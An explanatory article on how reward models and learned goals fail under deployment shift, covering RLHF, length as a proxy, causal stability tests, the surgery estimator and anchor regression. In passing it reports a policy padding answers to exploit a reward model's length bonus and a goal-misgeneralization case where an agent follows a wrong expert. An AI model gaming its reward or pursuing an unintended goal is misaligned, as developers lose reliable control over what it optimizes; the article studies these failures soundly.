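# Invariance, accuracy and deployment shift in reward models and learned goals

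## Reward models, learned goals and shifts at deployment

A reward model scores the outputs of another model. Developers train it on judgements, mostly from people and sometimes from other AI systems, about which of two outputs is better. They then train the other model, called the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or harmless answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better.

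Like any predictor, a reward model learns whatever regularities its training data contain. The data it receives in use always differ at least slightly from the training data, and any such difference is called a deployment shift. Only some of the regularities still hold after a shift. A developer could discard every regularity that might fail, which usually reduces accuracy, or keep the fragile ones and trust that the shift will be small. Causal statistics, the study of which variables cause which others, has methods for weighing that choice, and a small example makes its vocabulary easier to learn.

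### An invented example: correctness and length

Suppose a company collects pairs of answers to technical questions, with one correct answer and one wrong one in each pair. Careful raters always choose the correct one. The reward model can detect which answer is correct in 60% of the pairs, but in the other 40% the error is too subtle for it.

Length is also a clue, because the people who wrote the answers wrote more when they knew the subject. The longer answer is correct in 80% of pairs, and this rate also holds among the subtle pairs. A reward model that scores only on correctness gets the 60% of pairs that aren't subtle right and guesses on the rest, for an accuracy of 80%. If it instead uses length to decide the subtle pairs, its accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 92%.

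Now the company uses its reward model on answers from different writers, who pad when they are unsure. If the longer answer is correct in a share *q* of pairs, the length-using model's accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4*q*. Its accuracy falls to 68% at *q* = 0.2 and to a minimum of 60% at *q* = 0. The correctness-only model stays at 80% whatever the value of *q*. The two models are equally accurate at *q* = 0.5, well below the earlier 0.8.

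These figures are made up, but length is this unreliable in real datasets too. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) counted how often the preferred answer was also the longer one in six public preference datasets. The share ranged from 59% in a dataset about helpfulness to 34% in one about harmlessness, where a short refusal is presumably often the better answer. Existing reward models respond to length, or to something correlated with it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found rank correlations of roughly 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score in three open models, two of which had training meant to remove length bias. Such a correlation doesn't prove a bias, since the longer answers in a benchmark may also be better.

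### Features, mechanisms and causal graphs

The target is the quantity a model predicts, here the rater's choice. A feature is any property of the input that the model can use to predict the target, such as correctness or length. A mechanism is the process that generates a variable *V* from its direct causes, written as the conditional distribution P(*V* | causes of *V*). A shift can change this distribution.

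A causal graph draws these relations as arrows from cause to effect. In the invented example, the writer's knowledge has one arrow to correctness and another to length, and correctness has an arrow to the rater's choice. Knowledge is therefore a confounder, a common cause of two variables, and it is unobserved because the company never recorded it. Length has no arrow to choice. It predicts the choice only because it depends on the writer's knowledge, which also affects the choice through correctness. When the new writers pad their weak answers, the mechanism that generates length changes, and length no longer predicts the choice correctly. The mechanism that leads from correctness to choice stays the same.

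That makes correctness a stable feature, meaning its relation to the target stays the same under the shifts considered. Length is an unstable feature because its relation to the target may change. It is also a shift-sensitive proxy, a signal that predicts well in training but partly through an unstable relation. Relying on length is not a mistake on the training data, where it does predict the target. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports the same of a real reward model, which had learned surface cues that "genuinely predict" the chosen response in its training distribution.

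A medical case shows the damage an unstable relation can do. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, describe a model trained on hospital records to predict deaths from pneumonia. The model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true in the records because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. Such a model was meant to help decide whom to admit, so it would have rated asthmatic patients as low-risk before they had received that care. If the records had included intensive-care admission, a model could have used it together with pneumonia and asthma to predict death, and that relation would have held under a different admission policy.

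A predictor is stable only relative to a list of shifts. If the raters begin to care about brevity as well as correctness, the mechanism that generates their choices (the target) has changed, and correctness no longer predicts those choices as it did. Subbaswamy and colleagues' graphical test for stability accounts for this by requiring that the prediction not rely on any unstable arrow and that the mechanism generating the target stay the same.

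Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe how preference data become confounded when users judge answers to their own prompts, which is a common practice. Medical experts, for example, ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like detailed answers because of their profession. Their expertise affects both the prompts and the judgments. A reward model fitted to the pooled data can therefore learn to reward jargon in general, which would lead to answers full of jargon for lay users.

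### From comparisons to a policy

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

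Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large gap gives a near-certain choice. To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters so as to minimise the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

over all the training pairs, where *y*⁺ is the answer the rater chose and *y*⁻ the one the rater rejected. In the subtle pairs of the invented example, length is the only clue left and it is right 80% of the time. The best fit there puts the longer answer ahead by ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39 points. That is the bonus for being long, and nothing in the formula marks it as different in kind from the bonus for being correct.

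A reward model's predicted choices depend only on differences between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so a score does not measure whether an answer is good in absolute terms. Many reward functions also explain the same comparisons, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that a spurious feature can then be indistinguishable from a relevant one. For example, if the longer answer is the correct one in every training pair, more such pairs cannot separate length from correctness.

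With a fitted reward model in hand, developers train the policy, written π, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the same model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two policies' output probabilities differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is partly meant to keep the policy near the kind of answers the raters judged, because elsewhere the reward model is extrapolating.

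### The reward model and the learned goal

Training of this kind produces two objects that can fail under a shift.

A reward model predicts which answers people prefer, so its error in a new setting can be measured by collecting comparisons there and counting how often people prefer the higher-scored answer. Le and colleagues did this across existing datasets. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, agreed with held-out HelpSteer3 judgements 79.3% of the time. On another helpfulness dataset, from the AI company Anthropic, it agreed 61.0% of the time, where guessing at random would give 50%. The greater difficulty of the Anthropic data explains only part of the drop, because the same base model trained directly on them reached 72.6%.

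The two datasets differ in prompts, answer styles and labelling rules, so we can't tell from the result which difference did the harm. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar isolated one factor by creating their own labels. They scored answers by a fixed formula, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and controlled how strongly the two qualities were correlated in training. With a training correlation of 0.6, accuracy was 67.8% on new examples of the same kind and 59.7% on examples where the correlation was negative. Some of that drop has another cause, because even a model trained with no correlation fell from 69.3% to 64.5% on its own reversed examples. The correlation accounts for the rest, a little over three points.

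The learned goal is the objective that a trained agent in effect pursues. It has no score to compare with a rater's choice, so observers infer it from behaviour, and several goals can fit the same behaviour. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow a red expert that did this. "Visit the spheres in order" and "follow the red agent" therefore called for the same actions throughout training. When the researchers swapped the expert for one that took the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway, although it could observe that it was losing reward. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. An agent's behaviour looks right in training, but under a shift the agent competently pursues an unintended goal.

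The reward in that experiment was correct, so even a perfect reward model doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the intended goal. An agent can also fail by faithfully pursuing a wrong reward. We can learn little about the policy by measuring the reward model's accuracy under shift.

### Where shifts come from

The world or the users can change after deployment. New customers ask about new subjects, writers pick up new habits, or a tool built for specialists goes on sale to everyone. Statisticians call the change covariate shift if the mix of inputs changes but the rule from input to target stays the same. A model with an accurate rule can stay accurate under covariate shift, provided its training data covered the new inputs. The training data don't constrain its answers to inputs they didn't cover.

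The standard of judgement can also change, even if the prompts and answers stay the same. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a change in the reward mechanism as a separate type of shift. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tested how stable people's judgements are by asking 404 people, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants who saw the same case again changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average, and more often on harder cases. When a participant's answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable, models trained on that participant's choices became less accurate over time.

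Some of the variation in raters' choices comes from fatigue or inattention rather than a changed standard. A reward model should ignore that part, but the choices alone don't reveal which part it is. This noise doesn't always average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers raters whose temporary condition biases them in the same direction each time, moving the preference for some answer from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that adds about 0.12 to the fitted score gap. The amount is trivial for one pair, but if it recurs across a class of prompts, it consistently raises the scores of one style of answer.

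Finally, training the policy changes the answers the reward model has to score, even if nothing outside training changes. The raters compared answers from some earlier source, and the policy's answers move away from those as training continues. In the invented example, the policy can gain the 1.39 points by padding every answer, after which length no longer indicates knowledge. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a learned reward as a proxy that can go stale or be exploited. Changing preferences make it stale, while the policy exploits it. Exploitation differs from the other shifts because optimization pushes the policy's answers towards whatever the reward model overrates.

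A shift from any of these sources can also be hard to notice. The reinforcement-learning taxonomy describes a robot that stands on the left 70% of the time, with a camera that records its side correctly. Later the robot stands on the right 70% of the time and the camera records the wrong side, so "left" makes up 70% of the camera's log in both periods. Likewise, a company that tracked only the lengths of its answers could see no change while *q* fell from 0.8 to 0.2.

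### Accuracy or insurance

Full invariance means using only relations that stay the same under arbitrarily large shifts in the specified mechanisms. In the invented example, that means dropping length and accepting 80% accuracy instead of 92%. The company gives up those 12 points every day, including days when nothing has shifted, but its accuracy no longer depends on *q*.

Whether to give up accuracy for full invariance depends on how far *q* can fall, and on whether the company cares more about its typical day or its worst one. In bicycle-rental records, Subbaswamy and colleagues found that a model using every feature had lower average error in unfamiliar seasons than a model restricted to stable features, but its error varied far more. The alternative to full invariance is to keep the proxies and assume a limit on how large the shift can get, called a shift bound. In the example the limit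 is easy to state, because using length helps as long as *q* stays above one half. For a reward model that scores open-ended text while a policy trains against it, setting a limit requires identifying the equivalent of *q* and explaining why it should remain stable.

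## Full invariance and what it costs in accuracy

A developer who cannot say how far *q* might fall can avoid depending on it at all. Full invariance requires a list of the mechanisms that might shift and a way to remove their influence from the predictions. Every method of doing this also removes some useful information, and the more precise methods require more knowledge of how the data are generated.

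### A graphical test for stability

An environment is a setting that produces data, such as one hospital or one group of writers. All the environments share a causal graph, but the mechanisms on the developer's list differ between them. An arrow in the graph (statisticians also say edge) is unstable if it belongs to one of those mechanisms. For a target *Y* and a set of features *Z*, the distribution P(*Y* | *Z*) is stable if any two environments *E*₁ and *E*₂ satisfy

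$$P_{E_1}(Y \mid Z) = P_{E_2}(Y \mid Z)$$

A correct graph can establish this, but data from a few environments can't, because the shifts can be of any size. A feature carries information about the target along a path, which is any chain of arrows between the two, whichever way the arrows point. Using a variable's value in a prediction, which statisticians call conditioning on it, closes a path if the variable is an intermediate step or a common cause. Conditioning opens the path if two arrows on the path point into the variable. For example, rain and a sprinkler both wet a lawn and may be unrelated, but someone who knows that the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off can infer rain.

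Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that P(*Y* | *Z*) is stable if the mechanism generating *Y* is stable and no active (open) path from *Z* to *Y* contains an unstable arrow. In the invented example of the reward model, length fails this test. Its path to the rater's choice includes the unstable arrow from the writer's knowledge, and in the subtle pairs nothing the model can detect closes that path. If the company had recorded each writer's knowledge, the model could have used that directly, and length would have added no information.

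The result depends on the graph being correct. One added or reversed arrow can make a stable distribution unstable, and the whole graph is harder to draw with confidence when there are more variables. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, the retitled 2022 journal version of the same paper, gives this as the framework's main limitation. For a reward model that reads free text, the developer also has no ready-made list of variables to put in the graph.

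### Dropping features

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) gives a medical example in which a model diagnoses lung cancer from records of whether the patient has chest pain and whether the patient takes aspirin. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking raises the risk of both cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin for heart disease. The records don't include smoking. The effects of cancer and aspirin on pain are the same everywhere, but the policy for prescribing aspirin to smokers varies between hospitals, so the arrow from smoking to aspirin in the causal graph is unstable.

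The simplest remedy is to drop features until no active path contains an unstable arrow. Aspirin must be dropped because a path leads from it back along the unstable arrow to smoking, and from there to cancer. Pain must be dropped too, because it depends on aspirin. With no features left, the model predicts the average cancer rate for every patient.

Dropping features requires the least from the data, since developers can fit any conditional distribution directly from the training records. But they still have to know which features to drop. Without a graph, they can collect data from several environments and search for a set of features whose relation to the target passes a statistical test of invariance. Such searches can keep features that should be dropped. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria simulated data from their cancer graph 500 times, with ten training environments each time, and ran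 a leading search method on the data. The only stable choice was to use no features, but the method kept all of them in 70% of the runs.

A search for invariant features can also drop features the predictor needs. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) constructs a case in which a predictor using both causes of the target has the same error however large the shift. In the training environments, every set of features that includes the first cause passes the invariance test. A standard, cautious procedure keeps only the features shared by all the passing sets, which leaves just the first cause. The resulting predictor's error has no upper limit in a new environment.

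### The surgery estimator

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria's own method, the surgery estimator, keeps the features and removes the unstable mechanism. It predicts as if someone had set the unstable variable by hand, an operation that causal statistics writes as do(·). Setting a variable by hand cuts every arrow into it, because its usual causes no longer decide its value. In the cancer example, the estimator is

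$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{pain}, do(\text{aspirin})) \propto P(\text{cancer})\, P(\text{pain} \mid \text{cancer}, \text{aspirin})$$

Neither factor on the right involves the prescribing policy.

For example, suppose 10% of patients have lung cancer. Among patients on aspirin, half of those with cancer and a tenth of those without report pain. The training hospital gives aspirin mostly to smokers, so 20% of its aspirin patients have cancer. For a patient with pain who takes aspirin, an ordinary model trained there estimates the chance of cancer as 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 56%. The surgery estimator uses 10% in place of 20% and gets 36%. At a second hospital, which gives aspirin to everyone, 36% is correct and the ordinary model's estimate is too high. At the training hospital, 56% is correct and the surgery estimate is too low, because it ignores that taking aspirin there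 is a sign of smoking. The surgery estimate is still closer than the 10% the developer would get by dropping both pain and aspirin from the model.

For some graphs, a formula gives the result of assigning aspirin using only ordinary training data, so nobody has to carry out the intervention. A known algorithm finds such a formula whenever one exists. The surgery estimator applies that algorithm to every subset of the usable features, fits the formulas it finds, and returns the one with the lowest error on held-out training data. If it finds no formula, it reports failure, and the researchers prove that no stable estimator of this type exists in that case. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so the search suits problems with a handful of variables.

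Surgery works in strictly more cases than dropping features. In one of the paper's graphs, an unstable variable *M* affects the target *T* only through a feature *Z*, and a hidden cause influences both *M* and *T*. Even a model with no features is unstable here, because the average of *T* moves with *M*. The surgery estimator averages over the training values of *M*,

$$P(T \mid do(M), Z) = \sum_{m'} P(T \mid m', Z)\,P(m')$$

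and this quantity stays the same whatever happens to the mechanism behind *M*.

Surgery can still discard stable information. If one of the arrows into a variable is unstable and another is stable, the intervention cuts both.

### Counterfactual correction

A more precise method removes the influence of a single arrow by estimating what a feature would have been without it. Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, use a graph of the same shape as the cancer example. Meningitis lowers blood pressure, and so do beta blockers, which doctors prescribe to smokers under policies that vary. The method first fits an equation for blood pressure:

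$$\text{pressure} = a \cdot \text{meningitis} + b \cdot \text{drug} + \text{noise}$$

It then subtracts *b* · drug from each patient's reading to estimate the pressure that patient would have had without treatment. The final model diagnoses meningitis from this corrected reading. The subtraction requires only the patient's reading and treatment, so it works for patients whose diagnosis is unknown.

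The equation must correctly describe how the variables' effects combine, as well as which variable affects which. Subbaswamy and Saria assume that effects add up without interacting, so the drug lowers pressure by the same amount in patients with and without meningitis. Subbaswamy and colleagues write that even an experiment cannot verify every counterfactual claim, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated at once.

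Subbaswamy and Saria measured the loss in accuracy on the records of 27,633 hospital patients, 388 of whom had a form of sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. They created the shift by removing most of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data. They scored the models by the area under the precision–recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls sharply with false alarms when a disease is rare. On data with the same distortion as the training set, the corrected model scored 0.38 and an ordinary model scored 0.45. On undistorted data, the corrected model did better, scoring 0.30 to the ordinary model's 0.24.

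A separate simulation added increasing noise to the counterfactual estimates. With enough noise, the corrected model did worse in the new hospital than a model that used the unstable features uncorrected. A bad correction can therefore reduce accuracy in training without protecting the model in a new hospital.

### When the target's own mechanism shifts

Dropping features cannot help if the mechanism that generates the target shifts, because every distribution P(*Y* | *Z*) then includes the part that changed, even when *Z* is empty. Surgery can sometimes still work if it also cuts the arrows into the target. The prediction then ignores the target's average rate and its causes, and uses only its effects. With the invented cancer figures, the estimate for the patient with pain becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, as if half of all patients had cancer. That estimate is stable across hospitals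 but badly wrong in any hospital where cancer is rare.

When the noise in a target varies between environments, predicting the target from its effects can be safer than predicting it from its causes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses a linear case with one cause and one effect. The error of a predictor based on the cause grows without limit as the noise in the target grows, while the error of a predictor based on the effect stays fixed at the variance of the noise in the effect.

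The target of a reward model is the judges' choice, so this kind of shift is a change in the judges' standard. The prompt and the answers exist before anyone judges them, so none of the model's features is an effect of the choice. Surgery therefore has no stable relation from which to predict the choice, and if the standard can change arbitrarily, the only stable reward model is one that scores every answer the same. A developer could instead define the target as the answer's true quality and treat the choices as its effects. A new standard would then not change the target's mechanism, but the training data would not record the target. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that research on indirect labels tends to assume a fixed relation between the features and the supervision signal, so this research has mostly avoided the problem.

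### The cost in linear models

Subbaswamy and colleagues calculate how much accuracy a stable predictor loses in linear models, where each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus Gaussian noise. A shift changes the weight λ on an unstable arrow. They compare the stable predictor with an oracle that uses every feature and is refitted to each environment. The stable predictor's regret is its mean squared error minus the oracle's.

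The stable predictor has the same error in every environment. Its error is the variance that remains in *Y* once the features are known, and stability fixes the distribution that determines this variance. In a Gaussian model, this variance is also the same for every value of the features, so a different mix of inputs does not change the error. When λ is zero, the unstable arrow carries no information, so the oracle's error equals the stable predictor's. When there is one unstable arrow and the oracle can use it, the oracle's error approaches zero as λ grows in either direction, so the stable predictor gives up the most information where the unstable relation is strongest.

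A case simpler than theirs makes the arithmetic visible. Let the target *Y* have variance 1, and let the only feature be *X* = λ*Y* + noise, where the noise also has variance 1 and λ is unstable. The stable predictor ignores *X* and has an error of 1 everywhere. The oracle's error is 1/(1 + λ²), which is 1 at λ = 0 and about 0.04 at λ = 5. Now take an ordinary regression trained at λ = 5. It predicts *Y* as 5*X*/26, and in an environment with weight λ its error is

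$$\left(1 - \tfrac{5\lambda}{26}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{5}{26}\right)^2$$

It has lower error than the stable predictor for any λ between about 0.1 and 10.3, a wide range around the training value. At λ = −5, where the relation has reversed, its error is 3.9.

The constant error is a special property of these models. *GRIT* (2025) splits a predictor's error under shift into parts and shows that a stable predictor removes only the part due to changes in the unstable features. Its error can still change when the mix of stable features changes. If new writers make subtler errors, for example, the correctness-only reward model might detect the correct answer in 40% of pairs instead of 60%. Its accuracy would then fall from 80% to 70%, even though the relation between correctness and choice hasn't changed.

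*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that causal reasoning resolves the conflict between accuracy and robustness by focusing on accuracy under interventions. This changes which kind of accuracy the developer prioritizes, but it doesn't change the errors in the linear case. The regression still has an error of 0.04 at λ = 5, and the stable predictor still has an error of 1.

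### Putting unstable features back

Subbaswamy and colleagues also offer a compromise for developers with some idea of which environments to expect. The developer writes that idea down as a prior, a probability distribution over the unstable weights, and starts from the stable predictor. The algorithm draws many environments from the prior. For each one, the linear model gives the covariance matrix of all the variables, and from that the mean squared error of any set of regression weights β:

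$$\mathrm{MSE}(\beta) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\beta^{\top}\mathrm{Cov}(F, Y) + \beta^{\top}\mathrm{Var}(F)\,\beta$$

Here *F* is the set of features in use. The algorithm averages this error over the sampled environments, adds the unstable feature that lowers the average most, and repeats until no addition lowers it.

They tested it in a simulation with one unstable arrow, whose weight was 5 in training. The prior was a bell curve centred on 5, and they varied its standard deviation from 1 to 4, with 1,000 sampled environments at each setting. The ordinary, unstable predictor had lower average regret than the stable one for standard deviations below about 3.1, but its maximum error was worse at every setting. The stepwise predictor, which chooses by the average, had the same maximum error as the unstable one until the standard deviation reached about 3.3.

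The simpler linear case shows how the two criteria come apart. If λ has mean 5 and standard deviation *s*, the regression's average error is

$$\tfrac{1}{26} + \tfrac{25}{676}\,s^2$$

The regression's average error stays below the stable predictor's error of 1 until *s* reaches about 5.1. At *s* = 2 the average is about 0.19, and the regression does worse than the stable predictor in only about 1% of environments. These environments barely affect the average because they are rare, but they determine the worst case, which ignores probability. Since a bell curve has no end points, the regression's worst error is unlimited for any *s* above zero. An average also lets many small gains offset one large loss, which is hard to accept when a failure cannot be undone.

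The prior matters most when the developer knows little about how environments will vary. A developer who sets *s* to 2 when the true value is 6 will keep the unstable feature and do worse than the stable predictor, even on average. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) avoids a prior over weights by looking for feature sets with low average loss and little variation in loss across the training environments. This replaces the developer's guess with the assumption that future environments will vary in much the same way as past ones.

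### Bike rentals and other real data

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the same trade-off outside linear models in the bicycle-rental experiment. They used 17,379 hourly records from a two-year period to predict the square root of the number of rentals from temperature, "feels like" temperature, humidity and wind speed. They trained on one season at a time and tested on the other three, repeating this with 100 random splits of the training season. Both models were random forests, which average many decision trees. One used all four features, and the other used only humidity and wind speed, which a search for invariant features had selected.

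| Mean squared error | All features | Humidity and wind speed |
|---|---|---|
| Training season (median) | 37 | 41 |
| Other seasons (average) | 51 | 58 |
| Other seasons (range) | 105 | 35 |

Invariance reduced accuracy on average, but the restricted model's largest error was smaller than the full model's. Squared errors can't be negative, so the full model's range of 105 means that its largest error was at least 105. The restricted model's errors averaged 58 and had a range of 35, so its largest error was at most 58 + 35 = 93.

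The experiment is a weaker test of stability than it looks. The search for invariant features used held-out data from all four seasons, including those treated as unfamiliar environments. A developer facing a new season wouldn't have that season's data. The researchers also say in an appendix that the mechanism generating the rentals probably varies by season. If so, the target shifts and no set of features is stable. The restricted model's error has a range of 35, far from the constant error that the linear theory predicts.

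An earlier test on the same records gave mixed results for surgery. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria held out each season of each year in turn, and the surgery estimator had the lowest average error in three of the eight cases. They attribute its successes to stability, since it tended to do best where ordinary regression did badly. But in the season where ordinary regression had its highest error, 47.7, surgery had an even higher error of 54.8. Anchor regression, which protects only against shifts up to a chosen size, had the lowest or joint lowest error in the other five cases.

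*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) found even less benefit from restricting features. On real datasets, models that used every feature were more accurate than models restricted to the target's causes, both in the training domain and in new ones. Adding features that the target causes also improved accuracy in new domains, and special-purpose causal learning methods did about as well as standard models trained on the causal features. These results are consistent with the linear theory, in which using an unstable feature improves accuracy until the shift is large. The shifts in these datasets may have been too small for restricting features to help, or the restricted models may have lacked some of the target's causes. The results are evidence against expecting full invariance to improve accuracy under ordinary shifts, but only weak evidence about extreme ones.

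### Stable predictors and the smallest worst-case error

The 2022 journal version of Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria's paper omits the linear theorems, the stepwise algorithm, the simulation and the bike test, so the figures for them come from the 2019 version. The later version still concludes that average and worst-case performance trade off against each other, and supports this with new theory and hospital data.

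Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that a stable predictor need not have the smallest possible worst-case error. The surgery estimator matches the ordinary predictor for an environment in which the unstable variable is uniformly random. The predictor with the smallest worst-case error is the one for the hardest environment, which is usually a different environment. In their counterexample with yes-or-no variables, the unstable variable agrees with the target 50% of the time in the uniformly random environment and about 59% in the hardest one.

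The researchers used 278,947 emergency-department visits to predict sepsis from vital signs, demographics, a blood test for lactate, and whether anyone had ordered that test. Hospitals have different policies for ordering it, so the researchers reweighted the test-set records to imitate hospitals where the link between sepsis and test orders ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. They compared an unrestricted model with three protected ones: a model without the lactate features, a surgery estimator, and a model trained against the worst ordering policy the training procedure could find. When the link was weak or negative, all three protected models beat the unrestricted one.

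The model trained against the worst policy had the lowest worst-case error by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Its worst-case error was only slightly lower than surgery's, and surgery did noticeably better in hospitals that mostly tested septic patients, so the researchers think surgery might be preferable on average. The model trained against the worst policy did worse than surgery when they measured the same models by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. This reversal is consistent with the theory, because the hardest environment depends on how the developer measures error.

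## Fitting a predictor to a stated bound on the shift

A developer who can state a bound on the shift can accept less protection than full invariance gives and keep more accuracy. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method for linear models. The user supplies a shift bound, γ, and the method returns the coefficients with the smallest worst-case error over shifts up to that bound.

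### Splitting the error with an anchor

Anchor regression needs an extra variable in the training data, called the anchor. It records a source of variation that no other variable in the system causes, such as the day of a measurement or the laboratory batch. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025), the anchor is the intensive-care dataset that each record comes from. The anchor isn't an input to the predictor, so nobody needs to know its value at deployment.

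A predictor with coefficients *b* is off by *Y* − *X*ᵀ*b* on each case. This error is called the residual, and the method splits it into two parts. If the anchor labels environments, the part it explains is the average residual in environment *e*, written μₑ. The other part is each case's deviation from that average, which has variance σₑ². Anchor regression chooses *b* to minimise

$$\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma \sum_e w_e\,\mu_e(b)^2$$

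where *w*ₑ is the share of the training data that comes from environment *e*. For a numerical anchor, such as a date, the explained part is the best linear prediction of the residual from the anchor.

Suppose a predictor guesses too high in one hospital and too low in another. Its residuals may average to zero overall, but each hospital has a large μₑ², and γ sets the weight on these terms. At γ = 1 the two sums add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares. At γ = 0 the differences between hospital averages don't count. As γ grows without limit, the method pushes every μₑ towards zero, and the predictor approaches full invariance to the shifts the anchor records.

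To compute the predictor, the user multiplies the anchor-explained part of every variable by √γ and runs ordinary least squares on the result. With γ = 4, the environments are twice as far apart in the transformed data as in the real data, so the predictor trains on an exaggerated version of the differences already seen. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020) point out in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* that statisticians had long used an equivalent estimator to make estimates of causal effects less noisy.

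### Why the penalty equals a worst-case error

The guarantee applies when every variable is a weighted sum of the others, plus noise, plus a contribution from the anchor. A deployment shift replaces the anchor's contribution with some new vector *v* and leaves the rest alone. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for any coefficients *b*,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{unexplained part})^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{explained part})^2\big] = \sup_{v \in C_\gamma} \mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y - X^\top b)^2\big]$$

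The left side is the penalized training loss. The right side is the worst-case risk, the largest expected error over all the shifts in the set

$$C_\gamma = \{\,v : vv^\top \preceq \gamma\, M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top\,\}$$

Here *A* is the anchor and *M* is the matrix of its effects on each variable. Under the inequality, the squared shift in every direction is at most γ times the average squared shift in training. Because γ limits the squared shift, γ = 5 allows shifts up to about 2.2 times the typical training shift.

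The theorem holds because a shift in a linear model adds a fixed amount to the residual. The noise is independent of the shift, so the expected squared error is the noise part plus that amount squared. The developer can measure the noise part within the training environments. The squared amount can be at most γ times its training average, and the penalty term equals that maximum.

Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, proves that the guarantee still holds if some environments are noisier than others, but the shifts must be additive. In the invented reward-model example, writers who pad when they are unsure reverse the effect of knowledge on length. This reversal changes a weight inside the system, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Rothenhäusler and colleagues leave such changes to future work.

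The theorem also concerns numerical predictions scored by squared error, while a reward model predicts a choice. Londschien says that *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) extends the penalty to ordered and censored outcomes.

### A worked example

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the method with one feature *X*, a target *Y* and a hidden confounder *H*:

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$$

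In training, *A* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. *H* and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. At deployment, a fixed shift *t* replaces *A*.

The causal coefficient is 1, because raising *X* by one unit raises *Y* by one unit. In training, a high *X* is also a sign of a high *H*, which raises *Y* further, so a predictor *bX* does better with *b* above 1. The extra weight uses *X* as a proxy for *H*. When the shift raises *X* by *t*, *H* is no higher than usual, so the prediction is too high by (*b* − 1)*t* on average.

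Substituting the equations into the residual gives

$$Y - bX = (1-b)A + (3-b)H + (1-b)\varepsilon_X + \varepsilon_Y$$

The first term is the part that the anchor explains. The penalized loss is therefore

$$(3-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1 + \gamma(1-b)^2$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$b = \frac{\gamma+4}{\gamma+2}$$

The coefficient is 2 at γ = 0, about 1.67 at γ = 1 and about 1.29 at γ = 5, and it approaches the causal value of 1 as γ grows.

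Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, give the general formula for models in which the shift moves only the features:

$$b = \beta^\star + (S + \Sigma_\eta)^{-1}\,\Sigma_{\eta,\xi}$$

β* is the causal coefficient and *S* is the shift bound, written as a matrix. Σ_η is the covariance of the noise in the features, and Σ_ηξ is the confounding term, the covariance between the noise in the features and the noise in the target. Anchor regression sets *S* to γ times the average squared training shift. In the example the noise in *X* has variance 2 and the confounding term is also 2, so the formula gives 1 + 2/(γ + 2), the same answer as before. A larger shift bound shrinks the contribution of confounding without ever quite removing it.

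Putting the coefficient back into the residual gives the expected squared error under a shift *t*:

$$\frac{4(t^2+1) + 4(\gamma+1)^2}{(\gamma+2)^2} + 1$$

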